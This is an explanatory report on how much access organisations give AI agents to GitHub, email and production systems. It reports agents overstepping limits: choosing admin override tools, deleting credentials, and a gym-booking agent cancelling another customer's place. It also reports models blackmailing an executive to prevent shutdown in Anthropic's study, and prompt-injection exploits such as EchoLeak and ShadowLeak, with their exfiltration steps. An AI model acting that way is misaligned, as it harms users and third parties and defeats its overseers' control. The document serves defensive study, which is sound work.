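# Giving language models access to email, production systems and security tools: how much privilege is reasonable

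## What does an organisation hand over when it connects a language model to its systems?

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it can explain how to empty a mailbox but cannot empty one. To let it act, an organisation connects the model to software that carries out actions specified in its output, such as searching a mailbox or restarting a server. Each such function is a *tool*, and an *agent* is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop for a person who has stated a task in ordinary language. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary in a text file.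 The agent turns this request into an email search, some retrieval and a write to the disk.

Organisations connect language models to email, to production systems (the live servers, databases and code that a business runs on) and to security tools (software that detects intrusions and can lock accounts or cut machines off from a network). Each connection needs a *credential*, which is a password, key or token that proves to a system that the caller may act. An organisation decides how much access to hand over when it chooses the credential, even if no one thinks of that as a decision.

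### One tool call, from request to effect

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses the running example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the service where many companies keep their source code. The assistant connects through the GitHub MCP server, a program that GitHub publishes. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for how agents discover and call tools. A user asks the assistant to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, the store of code for one project.

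1. The application that hosts the model sends it the request, together with a list of available tools. Each entry has a name, a description and the arguments the tool takes.
2. The model outputs a short piece of structured text: the tool name `list_issues`, with the repository's owner and name as arguments. Nothing has yet happened outside the model.
3. The application recognises the text as a tool call and passes it to the MCP server.
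4. The server turns the call into a web request to GitHub and attaches the access token that somebody put in its configuration when they installed it.
5. GitHub checks the token and, if the check succeeds, sends back the issues.
6. The application adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model either calls another tool or writes the summary.

The fifth step consists of two checks. *Authentication* identifies the caller, here by finding the account that owns the token, and *authorisation* determines whether that caller may perform the requested action. For authorisation, GitHub looks at the token's *scope*, the set of operations that a credential permits. *Scopes for OAuth apps* describes two headers in GitHub's replies, one listing the scopes the token holds and the other listing the scopes the action checks for. Scopes can only restrict access, so a token never permits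 more than its owner could do by hand.

GitHub never sees the prompt. The user may have written "only read, and only in this repository", which affects what the model is likely to output in step 2 but has no effect on step 5. Suppose the model outputs a call that overwrites a file in another repository. The server attaches the same token, GitHub runs the same check, and the write goes through if the token's scope and the user's own access cover it. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that training a model never to do something produces a restriction that holds only with some probability, which changes with the input. If a safeguard correctly refuses 99% of the time, an attacker can look for inputs that fall in the other 1%.

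The credential sets the outer limit, and the choice of tools can set a tighter one within it. An organisation needs to know the agent's *reach*, meaning everything its tools and credentials together let it read, change or send. Parkinson and colleagues define this more formally as effective authority, the set of (operation, resource) pairs that the agent can cause the whole deployment to perform at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server it can get at. An organisation applying this definition has to count the indirect routes too. For example, in the README for its server, GitHub (2026) advises users to keep the token in an environment variable or a protected file, and notes that some applications require the token itself in a configuration file. An agent that also has a command line on that machine may be able to read the token and call GitHub without going through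 the server. Its reach is then everything the token permits, even if the server offers it only a few tools.

### What one GitHub token opens

Parkinson and colleagues suppose that the user has connected the assistant using a classic personal access token, an older type of GitHub credential, with the "repo" scope. By their count this gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and it can use them on any repository the user can access. The task, summarising the issues of one repository, needs two read-only tools.

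GitHub's own documentation supports this. The README for an earlier version of the server, from June 2026, lists the scopes each tool requires. Of the tools switched on by default, 39 work with a token that has only the "repo" scope, and 16 of those can make changes, including creating and deleting files, pushing changes to a branch and merging a proposed change into the main code. In the paper's worked example, the user has access to 50 repositories, 48 of them private. The task needs two combinations of tool and repository, but the 39 tools make nearly 2,000 available, or a little fewer in practice, since some tools don't act on a single repository and the user may not have write access everywhere.

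Deleting a repository requires a separate scope, "delete_repo", and changing the workflow files that make GitHub run scripts automatically usually requires another. But "repo" also covers a repository's list of collaborators and its webhooks, which send automatic messages to an outside address whenever something happens in the code. No default tool changes either of these, but an agent with direct access to the token could try to.

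Since January 2026, GitHub's server has detected the scopes of a classic token and hidden the tools that the token cannot use (GitHub, 2026). The server also has a read-only mode, which withholds every tool that writes. Both features are useful, and read-only mode is a real limit for an agent whose only route to GitHub is the server, but neither changes the token's permissions.

A newer, fine-grained token restricted to reading that one repository would have suited the task almost exactly. But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may concern a different repository. Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme in which the agent is given extra authority for short periods. Without such a scheme, the user has to keep changing tokens or issue a broad one and leave it in place. The broad token gives the agent *standing access*,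 which stays in force whether or not a task needs it.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The broad token breaks the principle of *least privilege*, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, a program or user should hold only the access its task requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage when a program fails or a person makes a mistake. They also noted that when fewer programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine after it is misused.

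Applying least privilege requires knowing what the task is. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this is manageable for a phone app, because a developer builds the app for a fixed purpose and picks its permissions in advance, and an analyst can read the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no such fixed purpose. If a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is finished, least privilege means the agent can open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. Nobody could have written either policy before the user typed the request. A single credential for every task an agent might get must cover the permissions for all of them, so it will usually be too broad for the current task.

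Surplus access can do harm even when the program holding it is not malicious. Norm Hardy's paper *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard example, a compiler (a program that translates code) on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills. The compiler had authority from both the system and the user, and it could not distinguish between the two when it opened the file. It was not malicious, and both permission checks worked as designed. A *confused deputy* is a program that somebody tricks into using its legitimate authority for a person who lacks that authority.

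Agents are open to the same trick, and it takes much less ingenuity to carry out. A model receives the user's request, the descriptions of its tools and the results of its earlier calls as text. Some of that text may be *untrusted content*, meaning an outsider could have written it, as with an incoming email or a comment on a public issue. *Prompt injection* is placing instructions in content that a model reads, which the model then follows as if its user had given them. It is hard to eliminate because users often want an agent to act on what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarising an issue, finds that it depends on a second one, and summarises both. The agent has changed its task because of something it read, and the result is more useful to the user. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it moves the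 task, and they note that current agents lack good ways to establish where an instruction came from.

An agent with a GitHub token can be misused in the same way as Hardy's compiler if it follows an injected instruction. Parkinson and colleagues cite a May 2025 demonstration by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security firm Invariant Labs, in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The attacker had no credential for the private code and relied on the agent's. A token limited to reading the public repository would have stopped the attack even if the model had still followed the instruction.

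### Excess access is older than agents

Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures suggesting that excess permissions were common before organisations connected agents to many of their systems. Microsoft's 2023 report on cloud permission risks, which covered several cloud providers, found that identities (the accounts of people and programs) used only 1% of the permissions they held. In 2022, Koishybayev and colleagues examined 447,000 GitHub workflows, the scripts that automatically test and publish code, and classed 99.8% of them as over-privileged.

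The workflow figure deserves more trust than Microsoft's 1%. Microsoft sells tools for managing cloud permissions, and a count of unused permissions treats the power to list files and the power to delete a database as one item each, so the 1% is a poor measure of how much danger went unused. The workflow figure comes from a peer-reviewed study of a very large sample. A share so close to 100% suggests that defaults are more to blame than hundreds of thousands of separate misjudgements. If so, changing a default could remove much of the problem.

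Parkinson and colleagues also suggest that surplus permissions persist because the people and programs that hold them mostly never use them. Unused permissions cause no trouble, so nobody gets round to removing them. This has been tolerable with employees, who tend not to know what many of their permissions are. An agent, however, starts each session with a list of its tools, and an injected instruction can direct it to use any of them.

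### How much authority organisations now grant

Recent figures on this come largely from companies that sell security products. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets. Illumio, which published the survey, sells software that contains intrusions by restricting which systems can connect to each other. Seventy per cent of respondents said their organisations now let AI make decisions that required human approval a year earlier, and 76% had encountered at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year.

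Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports that about a quarter of respondents had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval. Similar shares had seen one access data it should not have or start an unapproved action. Roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment without anyone checking its work.

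These figures are self-reported, and nobody inspected the respondents' systems. The 70% could include an agent that sorts support tickets as well as one that deploys code. "Would let" describes willingness, which may not match practice, and a "warning sign" can be almost anything. While 84% of respondents claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. People who cannot see everything their agents do cannot count incidents reliably, so the true number could well be higher than the reported one.

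In a second vendor survey, reported in Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026), Palo Alto Networks found that nearly three-quarters of organisations let agents modify code, build and release pipeline configuration, or production environments. This is compatible with Illumio's much lower figure of three in ten, because Palo Alto Networks' question groups editing code, which a colleague may review before release, with changing a live system. The question also doesn't cover whether anyone checks the work. Neither survey measures how many agents hold a credential as broad as the GitHub token above. I conclude from them only that write access is common, and that unsupervised write access to production is a minority practice, though not rare.

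The Illumio results on controls are more telling, even though the company sells containment. Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, and it ranked last. Instructions and constraints built into the AI itself ranked near the top. These act at step 2 of the tool call, where they affect how likely a harmful action is but don't change what the credential permits. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice-president, attributes the gap to the difficulty of working out the right permissions for a new agent and people's reluctance to break a workflow that has already proved useful. Organisations therefore plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, but in his experience they rarely do.

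## Will a model keep to the access its task needs?

Many organisations in Illumio's survey rely on instructions and constraints built into the AI to limit what it does. This assumes that a model won't use access its task doesn't require. Prompt injection can cause it to do so, but it can also happen when nobody is attacking the agent. Several experiments published in 2026 measured how often models exceed the access they need without an attack. The rates range from a few per cent to well over half, depending on the model, the software around it and whether a tool has just failed.

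### When a narrow tool and a broad tool both work

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools. Any one of the tools can complete the task, but three have ordinary privileges and three have higher ones. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to raise a service's rate limit from 100 to 500 in a staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. The agent could update one staging setting or use an administrator's override that skips the usual checks. Qwen3-4B, a small model, used the override without first trying the staging setting.

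Because every tool is sufficient, an agent that picks a powerful one cannot have needed it. To make sure of this, Yang and colleagues had two models judge whether each tool could do the job, and then had human annotators review the scenarios and discard the doubtful ones. They also kept the tool descriptions neutral, avoiding words such as "dangerous" and "recommended". The scenarios cover eight domains, from databases to healthcare, and five kinds of excess:

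- using administrator rights where a user's rights would do
- affecting more people or systems than the task concerns
- making a permanent change where a temporary one would do
- skipping validation or approval
- exposing more data than necessary

The agent has up to five turns. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as "service unavailable", and a second call to the same tool succeeds. The higher-privilege tools work on the first call. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent has not yet ruled out every less privileged tool that could do the task. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it calls a higher-privilege tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

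Six of the 11 models scored above 30%. The two worst were small open models, Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and Llama-3.1-8B (55.9%), while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the far larger Qwen3.5-397B scored 33.3%. Infrastructure tasks, the closest of the eight domains to production work, had some of the highest rates (e.g. 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2). For most models, the most common kinds of excess were taking administrator rights and skipping safeguards.

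Tool errors had a large effect on overreach. GPT-5.2 overreached in 53 scenarios, but it chose a powerful tool first in only five of them. In 13 scenarios it turned to one after a single ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. In a scenario about enrolling a student in a course, Qwen3-4B first called the normal enrolment tool and received an error message with an instruction to retry. It then called an administrative tool that forced the enrolment through and bypassed the constraints. An organisation that tests an agent only while all its tools are working may therefore underestimate how often it will overreach.

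### Telling the agent to hold back

Yang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of instructing the agent to prefer minimal permissions and to retry at the same privilege level before going higher. They put this in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request). The instruction lowered the rates, but it helped less once the ordinary tools had started to fail.

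In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested another simple remedy in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* Three of the four researchers also wrote the paper with the GitHub example. They reran all 544 scenarios on eight models, with a label in each tool description giving the tool's privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They compared this with the plain prompt, the least-privilege instruction, and the label and instruction together. As a control, they added a note in the same format giving the tool's typical response time.

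The label alone reduced over-privileged choices by between a quarter and two-thirds on six of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made almost no such choices even without the label, and Llama-3.1-8B improved partly because it failed to finish its tasks. The response-time note produced no such reduction and made two models significantly worse, so the improvement came from the information about privilege.

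However, the benchmark's score leaves out cases where an agent calls a powerful tool after trying each ordinary tool once, even though a second call to any of them would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues counted these cases too. With the label alone, Qwen3.5-397B's over-privileged choices fell by 19.3 percentage points, but escalation after all three ordinary tools had failed rose by 15.1 points, so the model mostly used the powerful tool later instead of avoiding it. The instruction and label together did better, as the table shows for the five larger models. Each cell gives the percentage of scenarios under the plain prompt, then with both aids.

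| Model | Powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 → 2.9 | 77.2 → 39.3 | 18.8 → 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 → 0.9 | 62.9 → 51.3 | 3.9 → 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 → 1.7 | 87.3 → 57.0 | 5.5 → 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 → 0.0 | 16.0 → 2.4 | 50.9 → 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 → 0.9 | 7.9 → 3.3 | 11.9 → 20.0 |

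Kimi K2.5 looks fairly restrained in the first column, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios under the plain prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished few tasks for a different reason. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. The benchmark counts this as an incomplete task, but an organisation might well prefer it to the alternatives.

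These rates come from an artificial setting in which every ordinary tool fails on first use. When Parkinson and colleagues switched the errors off for two small Qwen models, the share of scenarios in which they used a powerful tool dropped to 8.1% and 6.1%. Real tools fail less often than the simulated ones, so the everyday rate should be closer to these figures, with more overreach during an outage. The labels also separated ordinary tools from powerful ones perfectly, which labels in a real deployment may not do.

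Developers have since released newer models than those in either study. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) describes a benchmark of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that also found substantial over-privilege. Tests on real tools are harder to arrange. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to working MCP servers, many of which need real cloud infrastructure. The study measures misuse under attack, so it doesn't settle how agents behave when they aren't being attacked.

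### Training the agent to hold back

General safety training does not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues used an existing method to teach two small models to refuse harmful requests. On a standard test of harmful behaviour, one model's score fell from 67.4% to 10.5% and the other's from 41.9% to 6.7%. But the first model's rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the second's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because the requests in these scenarios are legitimate, and the agent simply has a powerful way to carry them out.

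Training that directly targeted privilege worked better. Yang and colleagues first showed models examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a score for each attempt. A model gained 1 point for finishing a task with only ordinary tools and lost 1 point for using a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

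In both the training scenarios and the test, the first call fails and the second succeeds, so the models may have learned to retry, which is useful but narrower than learning to respect privilege. A rate of 27% is also still much too high for an agent that holds a powerful credential. Most organisations buy access to a model that they cannot retrain, so they depend on its developer for this training. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that privilege labels are a low-effort complement to enforcement outside the model, which a deployment still needs.

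### Can an agent work out what access it needs?

In these experiments, researchers gave the models ready-made tools. An alternative is to ask the model to specify the permissions a task needs before it starts, and then limit it to those permissions. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 command-line tasks. For each task, a model had to state which files the agent should be able to read, write or execute. Leading models often wrote policies that left out permissions the task required but granted others that the task didn't use or that exposed sensitive files.

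A developer could correct a model that only grants too much access by pushing it towards caution, but not one that also leaves out access the task needs. Giving the models more time to reason did not help either, because each made its own kind of mistake more consistently. Yan and colleagues got better results by having the model first simulate the task and list everything it might need, then audit each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and attacks succeeded less often on every model tested.

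There may also be no single right set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Several different sets of permissions are each minimal and sufficient for roughly 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's mail, calendar and file services, and for 3.2% of the Google tasks. These sets always permit different operations, so somebody has to decide which extra access matters less. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. A model that chooses without showing them is making a security decision for the organisation, even if its choice meets the definition of least privilege.

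### Wrong guesses about what an action affects

Agents overreach for at least three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. An agent may misjudge what an action affects, take a shortcut its user would not have allowed, or act against the organisation's wishes even after acknowledging them in its reasoning.

An ordinary request can easily lead a model to guess wrong. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to tidy a directory of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, was the only copy of the production credentials, though its name made it look like a leftover. A cautious agent would delete the two rubbish files and ask about the others. Three of the four products they tested deleted the credentials. The same kind of mistake can do much more damage, as when a coding agent erased the production database of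 the company PocketOS in 2026.

Qu and colleagues then ran about 7,500 trials on 500 scenarios of this kind. None of the prompts was malicious, and the agent could complete every task without going beyond what the user had authorised. One comparison used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the agent had permission to touch. The coding agent Claude Code exceeded its authority 17.1% of the time without this statement and never with it. For every model that they ran across the products, the statement lowered the rate by between 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points.

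Clear instructions do help with this cause of overreach, but only if the person writing them knows where the danger is. A user who asks for a tidy-up often doesn't know what is in the directory, and one who knew that `.env.old` held the last copy of the credentials would probably have moved it somewhere safe.

The software around the model mattered even more. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. In the other three products, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the rate ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another, so an organisation cannot judge an agent by its model alone. Qu and colleagues disabled the products' permission gates for the tests, so the higher figures apply to agents left to work without supervision.

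A second model can also screen each action before the agent takes it. Tu and Tu cite Anthropic's own test of such a classifier, which missed 17% of a curated set of 52 overeager actions, or about nine. Screening reduces how often the agent has to interrupt a person, but the credential's permissions still need to be narrow enough to limit the harm from actions the classifier misses.

### Shortcuts to the goal

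An agent can also understand the effect of an action and take it because it achieves the goal. In August 2026, an Australian man whom ABC News called Andrew described asking his AI assistant to book his gym classes. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, software that connects a model to websites, email and other services. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, it found a way round the booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's place, used this to remove the person at the top of the list, and reported that Andrew had moved from fourth to third. He asked it to put the other customer back, but it couldn't.

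The day after ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency responsible for cyber security, described the behaviour as *specification gaming*, in which an agent finds a loophole that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. It noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

The evidence for the story is thin, consisting of Andrew's account and his exchanges with the agent. Many readers doubted him because he works for a company that sells AI products. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories will usually reject this kind of behaviour. Steinberger also has an interest in the answer, and Andrew had not specified which version of Anthropic's Claude he was using.

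Even so, the technical explanation is plausible and exposes a gap in the idea of least privilege. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) also reports that the booking system had no safeguard against one user cancelling another's reservation. The agent could therefore do more than Andrew had meant to allow, and he had no narrower credential to give it. Few people would look for such a flaw to get into a gym class, so an organisation that judges what an agent can do by what its staff normally do with an account will miss whatever else the account allows.

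### Acting against the organisation's wishes

The best-known evidence of deliberate overreach comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of a mailbox at a fictional company. The models could read the messages and send email without approval. In the main scenario, a model learned from the mailbox that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The company's new direction also conflicted with the goal the researchers had given the model.

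Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before they went ahead. No model resorted to blackmail in control runs, which involved neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

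Critics object that the scenario was contrived, and Lynch and colleagues largely concede this. They had put the affair and the shutdown together in a small mailbox and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. They also knew of no such case in real use at the time. The 96% rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often an office assistant would blackmail someone, but the experiment does show that some models would misuse a mailbox under pressure without any outsider telling them to.

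Anthropic has since reported that its newer models almost never resort to blackmail in these tests. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scenario has been public since 2025 and models may recognise it. In the original study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that the situation was a test.

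Agents took unauthorised actions during several security evaluations in 2026. Bhushan (2026) argues in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that in at least one of these evaluations, they did so simply because they could do more than their task allowed. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, partly because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model and could test it far more thoroughly than any customer could. A customer who relies on a model to stay within its scope usually has much less evidence that it will.

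## How much access to email should an agent have?

Anyone who knows an email address can send text to an agent that reads its mailbox. An email agent is exposed to untrusted content every day, because part of a mailbox's purpose is to receive messages from strangers, whereas the coding assistant in the GitHub example was exposed to it only where outsiders could write in a repository.

A mailbox usually holds years of confidential material, such as contracts, salary discussions and passwords that colleagues have sent. Messages sent from it go out in the owner's name, so recipients tend to act on them as if the owner had written them.

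Email access, even if read-only, could also let an agent take over other accounts. Many online services email a reset link when someone claims to have forgotten a password, and some email login codes. An agent that can read those messages and open a web page could get into many of the services registered to that address, even if nobody connected it to them.

### What Gmail and Microsoft let an organisation permit

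Mail platforms divide access into scopes, which Microsoft calls permissions. The table lists the main ones for Gmail and Microsoft Graph side by side.

| What the agent should do | Gmail scope | Microsoft Graph permission |
|---|---|---|
| See senders and subjects, but not the text | `gmail.metadata` | `Mail.ReadBasic` |
| Read messages | `gmail.readonly`, which also shows settings | `Mail.Read` |
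| Write drafts | `gmail.compose`, which also sends | `Mail.ReadWrite`, which also reads, changes and deletes |
| Send | `gmail.send` | `Mail.Send` |
| File and delete messages | `gmail.modify`, which also reads and sends | `Mail.ReadWrite` |
| Change mailbox settings | `gmail.settings.basic`, which includes filters | `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` |

An organisation may want an agent to draft replies and leave the sending to a person, but neither Gmail nor Microsoft offers a permission that only allows writing drafts. Gmail's scope for drafts also covers sending. Microsoft separates the two. *Outlook Semantic MCP*, from the software company Unique, describes the company's connector between Outlook and language models, which has `Mail.ReadWrite` but not `Mail.Send`, so the user has to send each draft from Outlook. However, `Mail.ReadWrite` would also let the connector delete every message in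 the mailbox.

Both lists also lack permissions for three other sensible limits: restricting an agent to certain labels or folders, to messages from the past month, or to a set of approved recipients. The `gmail.labels` scope only lets a program see and edit the labels themselves.

An organisation that wants such limits has to build them into the connector, the software between the model and the mailbox. The connector holds the broad token and gives the agent a narrow tool, such as "read messages labelled Invoices". As with the read-only mode of GitHub's server, this works only if the agent cannot get the token some other way.

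Google's classification of Gmail scopes is a poor guide to how much harm an agent could do. Google classes `gmail.send` as "sensitive" and `gmail.readonly` as "restricted", a stricter class that requires a security assessment for apps that store or transmit the data on servers. This ranking makes sense if the main worry is an outside company collecting people's mail, but for an agent that may follow a stranger's instructions, permission to send is at least as dangerous as permission to read.

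The way an agent connects can also widen its access. According to Google's *Restricted Scopes*, any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the older protocols that many mail programs use, falls under Gmail's full-access scope, which includes permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. Ready-made integrations can also request more access than they need. In a forum thread, *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a user of the automation tool n8n wanted read-only access, but the login failed unless he granted more. Another user explained that n8n's built-in Gmail credential adds the modify and compose scopes automatically, and that a custom credential fixes this. This is only a forum answer, but anyone can check for the same problem by reading the consent screen before clicking "Allow".

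Google recommends a narrower kind of scope for most uses. It lets an add-on (a small program that runs inside Gmail) view messages, or write and send them, only while the user is interacting with the add-on. This suits an assistant that helps with the message on the screen, but not one that works through the inbox overnight.

### One mailbox or every mailbox

The same Microsoft permission can cover one mailbox or thousands. With *delegated access*, an agent acts with the signed-in user's permissions, so `Mail.Read` lets it read that user's mailbox. If an administrator grants `Mail.Read` as an application permission, the agent can read every mailbox in the organisation without anyone signing in. Practical 365's *RBAC for Applications Only for Exchange Online* warns that an unrestricted script with `Mail.Send` granted this way can send email from any mailbox.

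Administrators can limit an application to specific mailboxes. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* explains how an administrator defines a set of mailboxes, such as those of one department, then assigns the application a role that allows an action, such as reading mail, only in those mailboxes.

A limit on which mailboxes an application can read is easy to cancel by accident. Microsoft adds mailbox-limited grants to any permissions the application already holds in Entra, its identity system. If the application has an organisation-wide `Mail.Read` from Entra and an administrator then gives it `Mail.Read` for one department, it can still read everyone's mail until the administrator removes the older grant. Microsoft's test command ignores permissions granted in Entra, so it can report that a mailbox is out of scope when the application can still read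 it. Changes to the limited grants can also take up to two hours to reach an application in active use, so they are a slow way to stop a misbehaving agent.

Delegated access also raises the question of who can approve it. In *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, Heaton (2026) quotes Microsoft documentation under which users can, by default, give an app access to their own mailbox. Another Microsoft page describes a stricter default for new customers, under which users cannot grant `Mail.Read` or `Mail.ReadWrite` themselves. In late 2025, Microsoft announced in *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* that third-party apps would need an administrator's approval to access mail, with an exemption for some email programs. Microsoft (2026) extended the requirement to more contact and task permissions from June.

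The stricter default applies only to organisations that let Microsoft manage their consent policy, not to those with a custom one. The 2026 change also leaves existing consents in force, so an agent that an employee connected before the rules tightened may still have access. Heaton recommends reviewing the apps already connected before changing who can approve new ones. He also advises against banning assistants outright, because people would then forward work email to personal accounts.

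### What EchoLeak showed about reading email

In 2025, the security firm Aim Security found that an incoming email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose an organisation's data. Copilot is an assistant that draws on the organisation's own content to answer its users. Researchers named the flaw EchoLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks it down into four parts:

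1. An attacker sent an email to someone in the organisation.
2. Copilot retrieved the text of the email and followed instructions in it.
3. Copilot used its own access to retrieve data from beyond that email.
4. It encoded the data in an outgoing request that the attacker could observe.

Copilot was a confused deputy here, and the victim did not have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper about the flaw, calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit against a production system. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service and said it knew of no cases where it had been exploited against customers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that such an attack can work, but not of how often anyone has tried it.

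The data left in a web request, so the attack did not require permission to send email. An assistant with read-only access to email can still leak data if it loads an image from an outside server, opens a link or runs a web search.

Fixing one route for stealing data doesn't close the others. An earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, also began with a malicious email that led the assistant to search the user's inbox. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how Copilot then put the data into a link as invisible characters, which were sent out when the user clicked it. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, but EchoLeak later achieved a similar result without the click.

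ChatGPT had a related flaw. In the ShadowLeak demonstration, hidden text in an email instructed ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which was connected to Gmail and the web, to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have detected it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that this too was a demonstration, with no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

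Criminals have since started targeting assistants too. Heaton cites an account by the security company Malwarebytes, based on research by Barracuda, of phishing emails containing instructions that an assistant can read but a person cannot see. One email had hidden instructions for a summarising assistant to add a false priority task of changing a supplier's bank details. Even an assistant that cannot send emails or make payments could cause a loss this way if its user trusted the summary. Heaton recommends a rule that nobody acts on an assistant's suggestion about payments without checking the original message.

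### Reading a published success rate

Developers and independent testers measure how often injected instructions succeed per attempt. The risk also depends on the number of attempts, and an attacker can send many emails very cheaply, so a low success rate can make full mailbox access look safer than it is.

Suppose an agent resists 99% of injected messages. If an attacker sends 100 different messages and each independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Cutting each message's chance to 0.1% lowers that probability to about 10%, but an attacker who sends 1,000 messages raises it back to about 63%.

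Real attempts are not independent. A message that fails against a model once will often fail again, which helps the defender. But an attacker who can test messages on the same product beforehand can leave out the weak ones.

When comparing attack success rates, an organisation should check how many attempts the testers allowed, whether the attacker could adapt after a failure, and whether the product's filters were on. It should also check whether "success" means that the model followed the instruction or that data leaked. A rate for a model tested without the product's protections can overstate the risk of a well-protected product, while a rate based on one fixed set of old attacks can understate the risk because the developer may have trained the model to resist them.

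The harm from one successful attack depends on what the agent can reach. A 1% attack success rate may be acceptable for an agent that reads newsletters and cannot send data out, but it would be hard to accept for one that can search a chief executive's mailbox and write to anyone.

### Two failures without an attacker

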